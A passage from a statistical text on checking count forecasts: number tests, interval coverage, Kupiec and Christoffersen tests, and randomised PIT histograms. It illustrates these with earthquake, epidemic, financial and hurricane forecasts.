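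Whether a Poisson rejection is unfair depends on what the modeller claimed. The Poisson process is the only point process in which earthquakes occur at a constant rate, independently of past ones. A modeller who claims that earthquakes behave this way is committed to Poisson counts, so a failure caused by clustering is evidence against the model. Rejecting an ETAS model for the same reason would be unfair, because its modeller made no such claim. If the record contains only an expected number and nobody can recover the intended distribution, it is fairest to report the result under both the Poisson and a negative binomial specified in advance. If the two results disagree, the data do not show whether the expected number was wrong.

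### Uncertain parameters

The distribution of counts from simulated catalogues can still be too narrow. Modellers often estimate the parameters once and run every simulation with the same best-fit values. The spread of the simulated counts then includes random variation but leaves out uncertainty in the parameters.

If events are Poisson with a constant rate and the forecaster has seen 48 in four years, the best estimate is 12 a year. A Poisson forecast with that rate fails when five events occur in a year. But the rate is uncertain after only four years of data, with a 95% range of roughly 9 to 16. With a common vague prior, whose density is proportional to 1/λ, the posterior distribution of the rate (what is known about it after seeing the data) is a gamma distribution with r = 48 and β = 4. Averaging the Poisson forecast over this posterior gives a negative binomial with mean 12 and variance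 15, even though the events don't cluster. δ2 is now 0.032, so the forecast passes.

The result is a posterior predictive distribution. In general,

P(n | past data) = ∫ P(n | parameters) × p(parameters | past data) d(parameters).

With a simulation model, the forecaster draws a new set of parameters from the posterior for each simulated catalogue. More data reduce the variance added by parameter uncertainty. With 480 events in 40 years, the total variance in the example would be only 12.3, and five events would again lead to rejection. The variance due to clustering would remain, because it is part of the process itself.

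Small parameter errors can have large effects in ETAS. In the artificial catalogue of Nandan and colleagues, each earthquake directly triggered 0.96 others on average, a value based on typical estimates for California. A background earthquake therefore produces an average family of 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 earthquakes, counting itself and all its direct and indirect aftershocks. The average would be 20 with a value of 0.95 and 33 with 0.97. If 0.95 and 0.97 are equally likely, the expected family size is nearly 27, so including the uncertainty slightly raises the expected number and also widens the distribution.

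Savran and colleagues suggest that including parameter uncertainty could improve test results in future experiments. That would not correct a model that leaves out something important, however. Li and colleagues describe cells hit by the aftershocks of great earthquakes, where the observed count can exceed the counts in all 100,000 simulations. They attribute this partly to ETAS, which does not represent the slow build-up of stress on particular faults.

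### Weekly counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir

*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) tests how much the choice of distribution matters for a sparse record. Alim divided the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia into cells of three degrees by three degrees and forecast the weekly number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or larger in each of the 17 cells that contained earthquakes. The models were fitted to the first 80% of the weeks from 2010 to 2023 and tested on the last 144 weeks, a total of 2,448 cell-weeks.

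A cell-week counted as busy if it had at least three earthquakes. Alim calculated the exact distribution of the number of busy cell-weeks under each model, using the model's implied probability that each cell-week would be busy. The p-value is twice the smaller tail probability. This is close to a number test, but it counts busy cell-weeks instead of earthquakes.

Six cell-weeks were busy, but the ETAS model with Poisson counts expected only 0.72, too few by a factor of 8.3. It expected 123.8 earthquakes in total and 121 were observed, so it would easily have passed a number test on the total. The model spread the earthquakes too evenly, partly because it ignored aftershocks triggered by earthquakes within the forecast week.

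Alim tried two remedies. One kept the ETAS means but replaced the Poisson with a negative binomial, using a single dispersion parameter fitted to the training data. The other simulated the aftershocks within each week. Both gave realistic numbers of busy cell-weeks, but the simulations' expected total was 151.6 earthquakes, about a quarter too many.

Alim then froze the analysis and used models fitted to data through 2023 to forecast counts for January 2024 to September 2026, a period with seven busy cell-weeks. The table also includes two regression models that forecast counts from recent activity.

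| Forecast | Expected busy cell-weeks, first test (6 occurred) | p | Expected busy cell-weeks, blind test (7 occurred) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAS, Poisson | 0.72 | 0.00009 | 0.39 | 0.0000003 |
| ETAS, one dispersion parameter | 4.45 | 0.58 | 4.16 | 0.25 |
| ETAS, simulated aftershocks | 5.47 | 0.93 | 5.16 | 0.52 |
| Regression, Poisson | 0.54 | 0.000006 | 12.2 | 0.00000003 |
| Regression, negative binomial | 4.84 | 0.71 | 15.2 | 0.003 |

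The blind test confirmed the result for ETAS. The regressions failed for a different reason. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024 produced 45 earthquakes in one cell-week, twice the largest count in the training data, and the regressions extrapolated wildly from it. The negative binomial version forecast up to 9,957 earthquakes in a single cell-week. The Poisson regression predicted too many busy cell-weeks this time, so its failure does not support the claim that Poisson forecasts underestimate how often busy weeks occur.

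Another limit is that the p-values treat cell-weeks as independent given the forecasts. However, Alim also resampled whole blocks of weeks in the first test and obtained a range of about 2 to 12 busy cell-weeks, still well above 0.72. The result was less clear for cell-weeks with at least two earthquakes. The first test had 11 of these. The expected number was 7.6 under the Poisson ETAS and 16.6 under the version with a dispersion parameter, and neither model failed.

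The extra parameter also left the means unchanged, so in the blind test the ETAS forecasts still added up to only 64% of the 200 earthquakes that occurred. The worst error came in the cell with the magnitude 7.0 earthquake, where Alim had fitted the model to just 30 earthquakes in 14 years. The parameter that controls how fast aftershocks die out had reached the upper limit of its allowed range. After the week with 45 earthquakes, the forecast for the next week was 0.076, and eight occurred. Averaging over the decay rates compatible with those 30 earthquakes would probably have given a higher and wider forecast for that second week.

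## Checking how often the counts fall inside the stated intervals

Checking whether a forecaster has chosen the right spread takes many windows. If the forecaster states a 95% predictive interval every week, about 95% of the weekly counts should fall inside their intervals. The share that falls inside is called the coverage. Epidemiologists usually report coverage where seismologists would report number tests, but for central intervals the two amount to the same check.

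### Building a central interval

A central 95% interval runs from the smallest count at which F reaches 0.025 to the smallest at which it reaches 0.975, so it leaves at most 2.5% of the probability on each side. For a Poisson mean of 12, the interval is 6 to 19.

Apart from exact ties, the counts inside this interval are the ones that pass the number test with 0.025 in each tail, so the coverage of 95% intervals is the pass rate of that test. A 90% interval corresponds to 0.05 in each tail and a 50% interval to 0.25.

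### The label and the actual probability

Because counts are whole numbers, an interval rarely holds exactly 95% of the probability. It usually holds more:

| Poisson mean | 95% interval | Actual probability | Misses below, per 100 windows | Misses above, per 100 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 99.5% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 98.8% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 to 8 | 96.0% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
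| 12 | 6 to 19 | 95.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81 to 120 | 95.5% | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Suppose a forecaster expects 0.1 earthquakes a week in a quiet region, and 3 of 100 weekly counts fall outside the 95% interval. The forecast implies only about 0.5 misses in 100 weeks, and the probability of three or more is 1.2%. The forecast is therefore probably too low, even though the observed coverage of 97% is above the stated 95%.

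When the forecasts change from window to window, the tester should compare the coverage with the average probability that the intervals actually contain. For a year with 40 quiet weeks at a mean of 0.1 and 12 active weeks at a mean of 12, the expected number of misses is 0.7, whereas a 5% miss rate in all 52 weeks would give 2.6.

Huang (2026), in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, reports both figures for weekly syphilis notifications in Japan's 47 prefectures. The forecasts came from a negative binomial model whose mean and spread are outputs of a neural network. Huang refitted it once a year and tested it on the weeks from 2012 to 2024. Nearly half of the weekly counts were zero, so discreteness mattered a great deal. One week ahead, the results were:

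| Label of the interval | Probability under the model | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.1% | 78.1% |
| 80% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

These intervals contained the observed counts slightly less often than the model implied, even though they look much too wide when judged by their stated coverage levels. The shortfall is at most one percentage point, but it was distinguishable from zero at every level when Huang resampled the record in blocks of eight weeks.

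### Testing the number of misses

If every interval has the same miss probability p and the misses are independent, the number of misses in T windows follows a binomial distribution:

P(x misses) = [T! / (x! (T − x)!)] × pˣ × (1 − p)^(T − x)

With 20 windows and p = 0.05, the tester expects one miss. The probability of three or more misses is 0.075, and the probability of four or more is 0.016, so at the 5% level the tester needs four misses to conclude that the intervals contain the counts too rarely. Using the actual probability of a miss instead of 0.05 can change the number needed. If all 20 forecasts are Poisson with a mean of 12, p is 0.042 and the probability of three or more misses falls to 0.048, so three misses are enough.

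Too much coverage is harder to establish than too little. If the probability of a miss in each window is p = 0.05, the chance of seeing no misses in 20 windows is still 36%. It drops below 5% only at 59 windows.

Repeating the check over many windows makes it more powerful. A single number test of a Poisson forecast of 12 has a 12% chance of detecting that the true mean is 9. Testing 20 independent windows, and rejecting the forecast if three or more counts fall outside their intervals, raises that chance to 42%.

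Bank regulators face the same problem. A bank's value-at-risk estimate is the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, for example 1%, so it marks one end of a one-sided interval. Lopez's *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* describes the rule that US regulators were to apply from 1998. They would count the days in the last 250 on which the loss exceeded the estimate. Up to four such days were acceptable. If there were ten or more, regulators would treat the model as inaccurate and require the bank to hold more capital.

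The usual test of coverage in finance goes back to Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how well two miss rates explain the record, the stated rate p and the observed rate p̂ = x/T:

LR = 2 × {log[p̂ˣ (1 − p̂)^(T − x)] − log[pˣ (1 − p)^(T − x)]}

If the stated rate is right and the series is long, LR approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Four misses in 20 windows give LR = 5.59 and a p-value of 0.018, close to the binomial result. But the approximation can be poor. For 60 windows without a miss, it gives a p-value of 0.013, while the exact binomial probability is 0.046. The binomial calculation is just as easy, so there is little reason to use the approximation for a short series.

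Kupiec's test also has low power. According to Lopez, when the stated and true miss rates are small and differ by about a tenth, the test generally has at most a 10% chance of detecting the difference, even with 250 to 500 trading days of data.

### Misses above and below

Total coverage can be right even if all the misses are on one side. Suppose a forecaster issues 200 independent Poisson forecasts, each with a mean of 12, and nine counts fall outside the interval, all of them below it. Coverage is 95.5%, close to the expected 95.8%. But if the forecasts were correct, we would expect about four misses below the interval and four above. Each miss would have a 49% chance of being below, so the probability that all nine were below would be less than 0.2%.

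A tester should therefore report misses above and below the interval separately, with the expected number of each. When counts are small, the two expected numbers are not equal. As the table above shows, no count can fall below the interval when the Poisson mean is 3 or less, so a record in which every miss is above the interval may be what the forecasts imply.

### Whether the misses cluster

The binomial calculation and Kupiec's test use only the number of misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, argued that the count is not enough when the variance changes over time. A forecaster could state the same interval every week, too wide in quiet periods and too narrow in active ones, and still reach 95% coverage overall, but the misses would come in runs.

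Christoffersen's test of independence checks whether a miss is more or less likely right after another miss. The tester goes through the series and counts four kinds of transition. T₀₁ is the number of times a miss followed a hit, T₁₁ the number of times a miss followed a miss, and T₀₀ and T₁₀ are the corresponding numbers for hits. The two conditional miss rates are

π₀₁ = T₀₁ / (T₀₀ + T₀₁) and π₁₁ = T₁₁ / (T₁₀ + T₁₁).

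If misses are independent, both estimate the same rate π, which is the number of misses among all the transitions divided by the number of transitions. The statistic again compares two explanations of the record:

log L₁ = T₀₀ log(1 − π₀₁) + T₀₁ log π₀₁ + T₁₀ log(1 − π₁₁) + T₁₁ log π₁₁

log L₀ = (T₀₀ + T₁₀) log(1 − π) + (T₀₁ + T₁₁) log π

LR(independence) = 2 × (log L₁ − log L₀)

The tester compares this value with the same chi-square distribution as before. Adding the value to Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test of coverage and independence, with two degrees of freedom and a 5% limit of 5.99.

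For example, if five of 100 windows are misses, coverage is exactly 95% and Kupiec's statistic is zero. If the misses are scattered, with no two in a row and none at either end, LR(independence) is 0.53 and the p-value is 0.47. If all five come in one run in the middle, π₁₁ is 0.8, π₀₁ is 0.01, LR(independence) is 23.5 and the p-value is about one in a million. In a record of earthquakes or infections, a run like this would suggest that the forecasts did not react enough to a change in activity.

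The test has two limitations. It compares each window only with the previous one, so it can fail to detect misses that recur every December. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found it inappropriate when the variance rises and falls periodically, as it does within a trading day, and proposed alternatives. The variance of seasonal disease and storm counts is also periodic. The test also assumes forecasts one step ahead. If a forecaster issues a two-week-ahead forecast every week, one surprise can cause two successive forecasts to miss, so adjacent misses are not a sign of a fault.

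### Coverage of epidemic forecasts

COVID-19 produced an enormous number of interval forecasts, and most of the intervals for cases were too narrow. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran a public tournament from May to August 2021. Ninety participants submitted forecasts of weekly cases and deaths over 13 rounds, though most took part only once. Some stated a distribution for the count directly. Others forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and a simulation turned this into cases and deaths. Bosse and colleagues combined the forecasts by taking medians and compared them with an ensemble from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which consisted mostly of computational models. Two weeks ahead, coverage was as follows:

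| Forecast | Cases, 50% interval | Cases, 90% interval | Deaths, 50% interval | Deaths, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 38% | 69% | 77% | 100% |
| All human forecasts | 38% | 69% | 54% | 77% |
| Human, direct | 31% | 69% | 54% | 85% |
| Human, reproduction number | 46% | 62% | 15% | 46% |

Each percentage comes from only 13 forecasts. The 38% coverage of the 50% intervals means five hits, and correct intervals would produce five or fewer 29% of the time. The 69% coverage of the 90% intervals means four misses, and correct intervals would produce four or more 3.4% of the time if misses were independent. They were not independent, because the forecasts overlapped and were too low while cases rose, then much too high in the three weeks after the mid-July peak. The evidence that the case intervals were too narrow is therefore weaker than 3.4% suggests.

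The death forecasts derived from reproduction numbers failed more clearly. Seven of 13 counts fell outside the 90% interval. If the intervals were accurate and misses were independent, that many misses would happen about once in 10,000 attempts. Participants could not see the deaths their forecasts implied or adjust the assumed fatality rate.

In a much larger American study, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead by 24 teams. Most were for single counties. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of the counts at the national, state and county levels, and that team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The lowest coverage for 95% intervals was 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of the counts at any level.

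The millions of forecasts all describe the same 73 weeks, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Even so, coverage of the 95% intervals was consistently best when cases were low and dropped below 50% as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. Teams generally predicted too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling. In December 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the combined forecast because of repeated periods of low coverage.

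A simple baseline, which predicted that next week's cases would equal this week's, beat most teams when cases were changing quickly. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals, which reflected the uncertainty about where cases were heading.

One remedy is to base the spread on a method's own recent errors. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, matched the latest weeks of data to a library of simulated outbreaks and used the median continuation as the mean of a negative binomial distribution. They then estimated its dispersion separately for each horizon from the differences between earlier forecasts and the cases that followed. In 23,068 forecasts for US states between August 2020 and March 2023, coverage was close to the stated level for every interval they checked, from 10% to 99%. It was slightly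 too high for intervals up to 70% and slightly too low from 80%. The result is encouraging, but they designed the method knowing how the pandemic had gone, and averages over the whole period could hide low coverage during growth phases.

Intervals can also contain the observed values too often. In *Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations in Wisconsin*, Aravamuthan, Mandujano Reyes and colleagues (2023) forecast cases in seven regions during the surge of autumn 2020. For forecasts seven days ahead, their 20% intervals contained 32% of the values, their 50% intervals 71% and their 90% intervals 99%. They concluded that the intervals were wider than necessary.

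That conclusion depends on what they used as the outcome. For cases, they used their model's median estimate, made with data from 14 days later, instead of the reported count. An estimated median has less random scatter than a count, so it should fall inside a predictive interval too often even if the interval is right. For hospital admissions, they used the observed numbers, and the result was different. Seven days ahead, the 20% interval covered 56% of the observations, but the 90% interval covered only 85%. The forecast distribution had too little probability both near its centre and in its tails, so widening or narrowing all the intervals together would not correct it.

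### Intervals for a sum of regions

Good coverage in every region does not guarantee good coverage of the total. Huang's model performed well in single prefectures, but its one-week-ahead 95% intervals for the whole of Japan contained the national count in only 83% of weeks for syphilis. That is roughly 115 misses in 677 weeks, compared with about 34 expected from correct intervals. Coverage was 86% for a severe form of E. coli infection, 81% for legionellosis and 92% for amebiasis.

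Huang identifies two causes. One is that reporting drops in all prefectures at once on public holidays. The national syphilis interval contained the count in only 41% of the 63 weeks that included New Year, Golden Week or Obon, compared with 87% of the other weeks. Those 63 weeks were fewer than a tenth of the total but accounted for nearly a third of the misses.

The other cause is a weak correlation between prefectures. The model treats their counts as independent once the past is known, and calculates the national variance by adding up the prefectures' variances. If S regions have equal variances and every pair has a correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is larger than this by a factor of

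1 + (S − 1)ρ.

In Huang's data, the average correlation between the prefectures' forecast errors was only 0.01 to 0.03, but with 47 prefectures, even ρ = 0.02 gives a variance factor of 1.92. The true standard deviation is then 39% larger than the model's, and a nominal 95% interval contains the total about 84% of the time, assuming the total is roughly normal. When Huang widened the national intervals using a variance factor estimated from earlier forecast weeks, coverage rose to between 92% and 96%.

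Earthquake forecasters run the same risk if they treat cells as independent when adding up their distributions, because a single large sequence can raise the counts in many cells together. With simulated catalogues, they can avoid the problem by adding up the cell counts within each catalogue before calculating the interval, provided the model simulates whatever makes those counts rise and fall together.

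### NOAA's seasonal hurricane ranges

Every May, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues separate ranges for how many named storms the coming Atlantic hurricane season will have, how many of them will become hurricanes, and how many will become major hurricanes, with winds of at least 111 miles per hour. It gives each range a probability of 70%, meaning that activity should fall within the range in 70% of seasons with similar conditions (NOAA, 2026).

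Saving Seafood (2025) reproduces the ranges for 2025, and the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* has the counts. For 2026, the ranges are in NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026) and the counts are in NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The last column of the table shows the probability that a count would fall inside the range if it followed a Poisson distribution whose mean is the middle of the range.

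| Season and event | May range | Observed | Result | Poisson probability of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, named storms | 13 to 19 | 13 | Inside | 62% |
| 2025, hurricanes | 6 to 10 | 5 | Below | 62% |
| 2025, major hurricanes | 3 to 5 | 4 | Inside | 55% |
| 2026, named storms | 8 to 14 | 10 | Inside | 71% |
| 2026, hurricanes | 3 to 6 | 1 | Below | 66% |
| 2026, major hurricanes | 1 to 3 | 1 | Inside | 72% |

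Four of the six counts (67%) fell inside their ranges, about as many as the label implies. The six are not independent, because every major hurricane is also a hurricane and a named storm. NOAA's later update for 2026, issued after two storms had formed, lowered the hurricane range to 2 to 6, but the season's count of one was still below it. Other forecasters also predicted too many hurricanes in 2025, when every provider ForecastWatch tracked predicted more than five.

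The Poisson column suggests that the 2025 ranges were too narrow for their stated 70% probability. Even if NOAA had known the expected number exactly, Poisson scatter would have put more than 30% of counts outside each range, and any uncertainty about the expected number would have increased that share.

Coverage over the longer record is roughly the stated 70%. Hot Air's *How Well Does NOAA’s Hurricane Outlook Actually Perform* (2026), an article on a political commentary site, counts about 17 of 25 years (68%) in which the number of named storms fell within the May range. The tally is approximate, since the article also refers to 26 years and 69%. Even if the count is exact, 17 of 25 is compatible with true coverage anywhere from about 47% to 85%, so the range could still be considerably too narrow or too wide. The article also reports that NOAA tended to forecast too little activity in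 busy seasons, the opposite of the error in the two recent hurricane misses.

NOAA's published comparison of seasonal forecasts with observed counts uses the average of each forecast range. The differences show how far off the forecasts were and in which direction, but checking coverage requires the limits of each range.

### Full coverage with every count too low

None of the six storm counts was above the middle of its range, although coverage was close to 70%. Coverage measures only whether counts fall inside their ranges, so coverage can be right even when the forecasts are too high.

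A wide interval can contain most of the counts even when the forecast mean is badly wrong. A negative binomial forecast with mean 12 and variance 36 has a nominal 95% interval of 3 to 26, which contains 95.9% of the forecast probability. If the true counts are Poisson with a mean of 6, half the forecast mean, 93.8% of them still fall inside. In 100 windows, the tester would expect about six misses instead of four, a difference that chance easily explains. Counting the misses above and below the interval separately would help somewhat, because nearly all of them would be below it.

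Forecasts can be systematically too high without any count falling outside its interval. Suppose a forecaster issues 20 Poisson forecasts with a mean of 12, and every count is between 6 and 11. Coverage is 100%, and all 20 number tests pass. If the windows are independent, correct forecasts would produce no misses 43% of the time, so the absence of misses is unremarkable. But a correct forecast gives a count from 6 to 11 a probability of only 44% in each window, so the probability of 20 such counts in a row is less than one in ten million. To detect the pattern, the tester has to record where each count fell in its predictive distribution.

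## Reading where each count falls in its predictive distribution

The simplest measure of where a count fell is δ2, or F(n). The number test uses it only to check whether the count was extreme, but over many windows the less extreme values are informative too. If the forecasts are right, the values of δ2 should be uniformly distributed, with about a tenth between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1.

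Dawid proposed judging forecasts this way in 1984. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the underlying result, the probability integral transform (PIT), back at least to Pearson in 1933. The tester uses the forecast for each window to convert that window's count to a value from 0 to 1, so a quiet week and a week after a large earthquake can be compared on the same scale.

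The proof is short for a continuous quantity X, such as a temperature. If X follows the forecast distribution F, and F is strictly increasing, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

F⁻¹(u) is the value at which F reaches u. A quantity is uniform if it falls at or below u with probability u, for every u between 0 and 1.

### Why raw δ2 values are not uniform

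The proof requires a value at which F equals exactly u. For a count, there is usually no such value, because F jumps at each whole number. Under a Poisson forecast of 0.1 events, F(0) is 0.905 and F(1) is 0.995, so δ2 cannot be below 0.905, however good the forecast is.

The average of δ2 under a correct forecast follows from a symmetry argument. Let N be the observed count and M a second count drawn independently from the same distribution. F(N) is the probability that M is at most N, so the average of F(N) is P(M ≤ N). M is as likely to be smaller than N as to be larger, so each of these has probability (1 − P(M = N))/2. Adding the probability of a tie gives

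mean of δ2 = 1/2 + 1/2 × Σ P(n)²,

where the sum runs over all possible counts. For a Poisson mean of 0.1, the sum of squared probabilities is 0.827 and the average δ2 is 0.91. It falls to 0.65 for a mean of 1, 0.54 for 12 and 0.51 for 100. A tester who expected an average of 0.5 would conclude that a year of correct forecasts for quiet days had been far too low. The average of δ1 is equally high, by the same argument, so using δ1 instead would suggest the opposite error.

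Savran and colleagues treated raw δ2 values as uniform when they tested aftershock forecasts for Ridgecrest, California. This does little harm when counts are in the hundreds. The discreteness of the counts also pushes δ2 upward. Overprediction lowers δ2, so discreteness cannot explain the overprediction they found.

### PIT values for counts

One remedy is to spread each count at random over the jump it causes. The randomised PIT value is

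u = F(n − 1) + v × [F(n) − F(n − 1)],

where v is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each window, and F(−1) is 0. If the forecast is correct, n occurs with probability P(n), and u is then uniform over an interval of exactly that length. The intervals for all possible counts fit together to cover the scale from 0 to 1, so u is uniform overall. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit this general version to Brockwell.

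*Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) misprints the first term of the formula as F(n) instead of F(n − 1), as does the documentation of the R function *pit_histogram_sample*. For a window with no events and a forecast of 0.1, the misprinted formula would give a position between 0.905 and 1.81, although positions cannot exceed 1.

With simulated catalogues, the tester can rank the observed count among the simulated counts, breaking ties at random. Weather forecasters have long done this with sets of simulations, and they call the resulting chart a verification rank histogram. Thorarinsdottir (2013), in *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform*, extended the method to models of events in space and time and described it as a generalisation of the number test.

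Randomisation has an obvious drawback: two testers with the same forecasts and the same counts get different values. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a histogram that avoids this. Instead of placing each count at one random point in its interval, the tester spreads it evenly over the whole interval. The share of window i that lies at or below u is

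Fᵢ(u) = 0 if u ≤ F(n − 1)

Fᵢ(u) = [u − F(n − 1)] / [F(n) − F(n − 1)] if u lies between F(n − 1) and F(n)

Fᵢ(u) = 1 if u ≥ F(n)

The tester averages Fᵢ(u) over all windows, and the height of each bar is the increase in this average across its bin. Suppose there are ten bins and 12 events occur under a Poisson forecast of 12. The interval runs from 0.462 to 0.576, so the window contributes 34% of its weight to the bin from 0.4 to 0.5 and 66% to the next. An empty window under a forecast of 0.1 contributes about 11% of its weight to each of the first nine bins and almost nothing to the last. This nearly even spread is reasonable because an empty window provides very little evidence about a forecast that low.

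The result is the same as averaging over infinitely many sets of random numbers. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that removing the random noise also gives tests more power.

To summarize each window with a single number, the tester can use the midpoint of the interval, (F(n − 1) + F(n))/2. Its average under a correct forecast is exactly one half. In the notation above, the mean of F(N − 1) is P(M < N), and the mean of F(N) is P(M ≤ N), which equals P(M ≥ N) by symmetry. These two means add up to 1. Midpoints are still not uniform when counts are small, so they are suitable for averages but not for histograms.

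### The bias measure of epidemic forecasting

Epidemiologists arrived at the midpoint by another route. Funk and colleagues wanted a measure of whether a model systematically predicts too many or too few cases. This was a practical concern, since most forecasts made during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 turned out to be too high. They defined the bias of a forecast as

B = 1 − F(n) − F(n − 1).

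It is 1 if the whole predictive distribution lies above the observed count and −1 if all of it lies below. Since δ1 = 1 − F(n − 1) and δ2 = F(n), the bias is simply

B = δ1 − δ2.

The epidemiologists' bias also equals 1 minus twice the midpoint, so it averages zero under a correct forecast, and a positive average points to overprediction. Readers can calculate it from any seismology paper that reports both scores of the number test.

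Here are the measures for eight Poisson forecasts with different means. The random numbers v are one possible draw.

| Forecast mean | Count | δ1 | δ2 | Midpoint | Bias, δ1 − δ2 | v | Randomised PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.452 | 0.095 | 0.71 | 0.642 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.18 | 0.109 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.777 | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.219 | 0.55 | 0.407 |
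| 3 | 2 | 0.801 | 0.423 | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.34 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.265 | 0.195 | 0.610 | 0.92 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.809 | 0.313 | 0.252 | 0.495 | 0.47 | 0.249 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.910 | 0.155 | 0.122 | 0.755 | 0.09 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.895 | 0.157 | 0.131 | 0.739 | 0.63 | 0.137 |

All eight forecasts pass the number test comfortably. The average δ2 is 0.42, which is 0.21 below the average of 0.63 that the formula gives for these forecasts. Comparing it with 0.5 would understate the shortfall as 0.08. The shortfall is easier to see in the midpoints, which average 0.27 and have an expected value of 0.5 whatever the forecast means are. The average bias is 0.46.

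### What the shape of the histogram indicates

With enough windows, the tester can plot a histogram of the PIT values. For several kinds of error, the table gives the percentage of PIT values that would fall in each fifth of the scale over a very long series. The negative binomial distribution in the table has mean 12 and variance 36.

| Forecast | True distribution | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
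|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 12 | Poisson, mean 12 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Poisson, mean 12 | Poisson, mean 9 | 52 | 23 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Poisson, mean 12 | Poisson, mean 15 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 49 |
| Poisson, mean 12 | Negative binomial | 35 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Negative binomial | Poisson, mean 12 | 6 | 21 | 33 | 31 | 9 |
| Poisson, mean 12 | Poisson, mean 9 in half the windows, 15 in the rest | 29 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 26 |

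Overprediction concentrates the values at the low end, and underprediction concentrates them at the high end. Forecasts that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram because too many counts fall in both tails. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle.

The U in the fourth row is lopsided even though the forecast mean is exactly right. The true distribution is skewed, so counts fall below its mean more often than above it. A tester who looked only at the tall bar on the left would wrongly conclude that the expected number was too high.

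Gneiting and Ranjan judge whether a forecast is too narrow or too wide by comparing the variance of its PIT values with 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They call the forecast underdispersed if the variance is larger than 1/12 and overdispersed if it is smaller. This works best when the values are centred near 0.5. In the second row of the table, the variance is well below 1/12 because the forecast is too high, not too wide, and the values crowd together at one end.

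Thorarinsdottir tried the histograms on simulated patterns of points in a square divided into 400 cells. One pattern was clustered and contained 376 points. A Poisson model with that expected total would pass a number test on the whole square, but its histogram was U-shaped because the pattern had more crowded cells and more empty ones than the model predicted. For a pattern whose points repelled each other, the Poisson histogram was hump-shaped.

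The method was less successful with a pattern of 73 points that thinned out from one side of the square to the other. A model that spread the points evenly gave a histogram no worse than the true model's. The cells averaged only 0.18 points each, so the random numbers largely determined the PIT values. When Thorarinsdottir used ten times as much data, the histogram showed the even model's error.

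Real histograms are often less clear than the table. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) compared methods for forecasting weekly cases of influenza-like illness in Switzerland, one week ahead, over 213 weeks. Three of the models had a distinct peak in the first bin, which Held and Meyer interpret as some evidence of either bias or too little spread. The other bars can help tell these apart. Forecasts that are too high everywhere should give bars that fall steadily from left to right, as in the second row of the table. A tall first bar with the rest roughly level suggests instead that the forecasts gave too little probability to unusually low counts.

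In this comparison, Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, had a better histogram than the best model but made worse forecasts. Its histogram lacked the peak seen in the best model's, yet its typical error was 5,614 cases, compared with 1,769 for the best model. Prophet's predictive distributions were wide enough to match its large errors.

### Errors that cancel

In the last row of the table, the forecast of 12 is too high in half the windows and too low in the other half. The average bias is therefore close to zero, and the histogram looks much like that of a forecast that is too narrow. The American COVID-19 forecasts had this kind of error as cases rose and fell. Widening the intervals would flatten the histogram without correcting either error. Separate histograms for rising and falling periods would show the two biases. The tester must define these groups from what was known when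 the forecasts were made, because sorting windows by their outcome, such as into high and low counts, would make even correct forecasts look biased.

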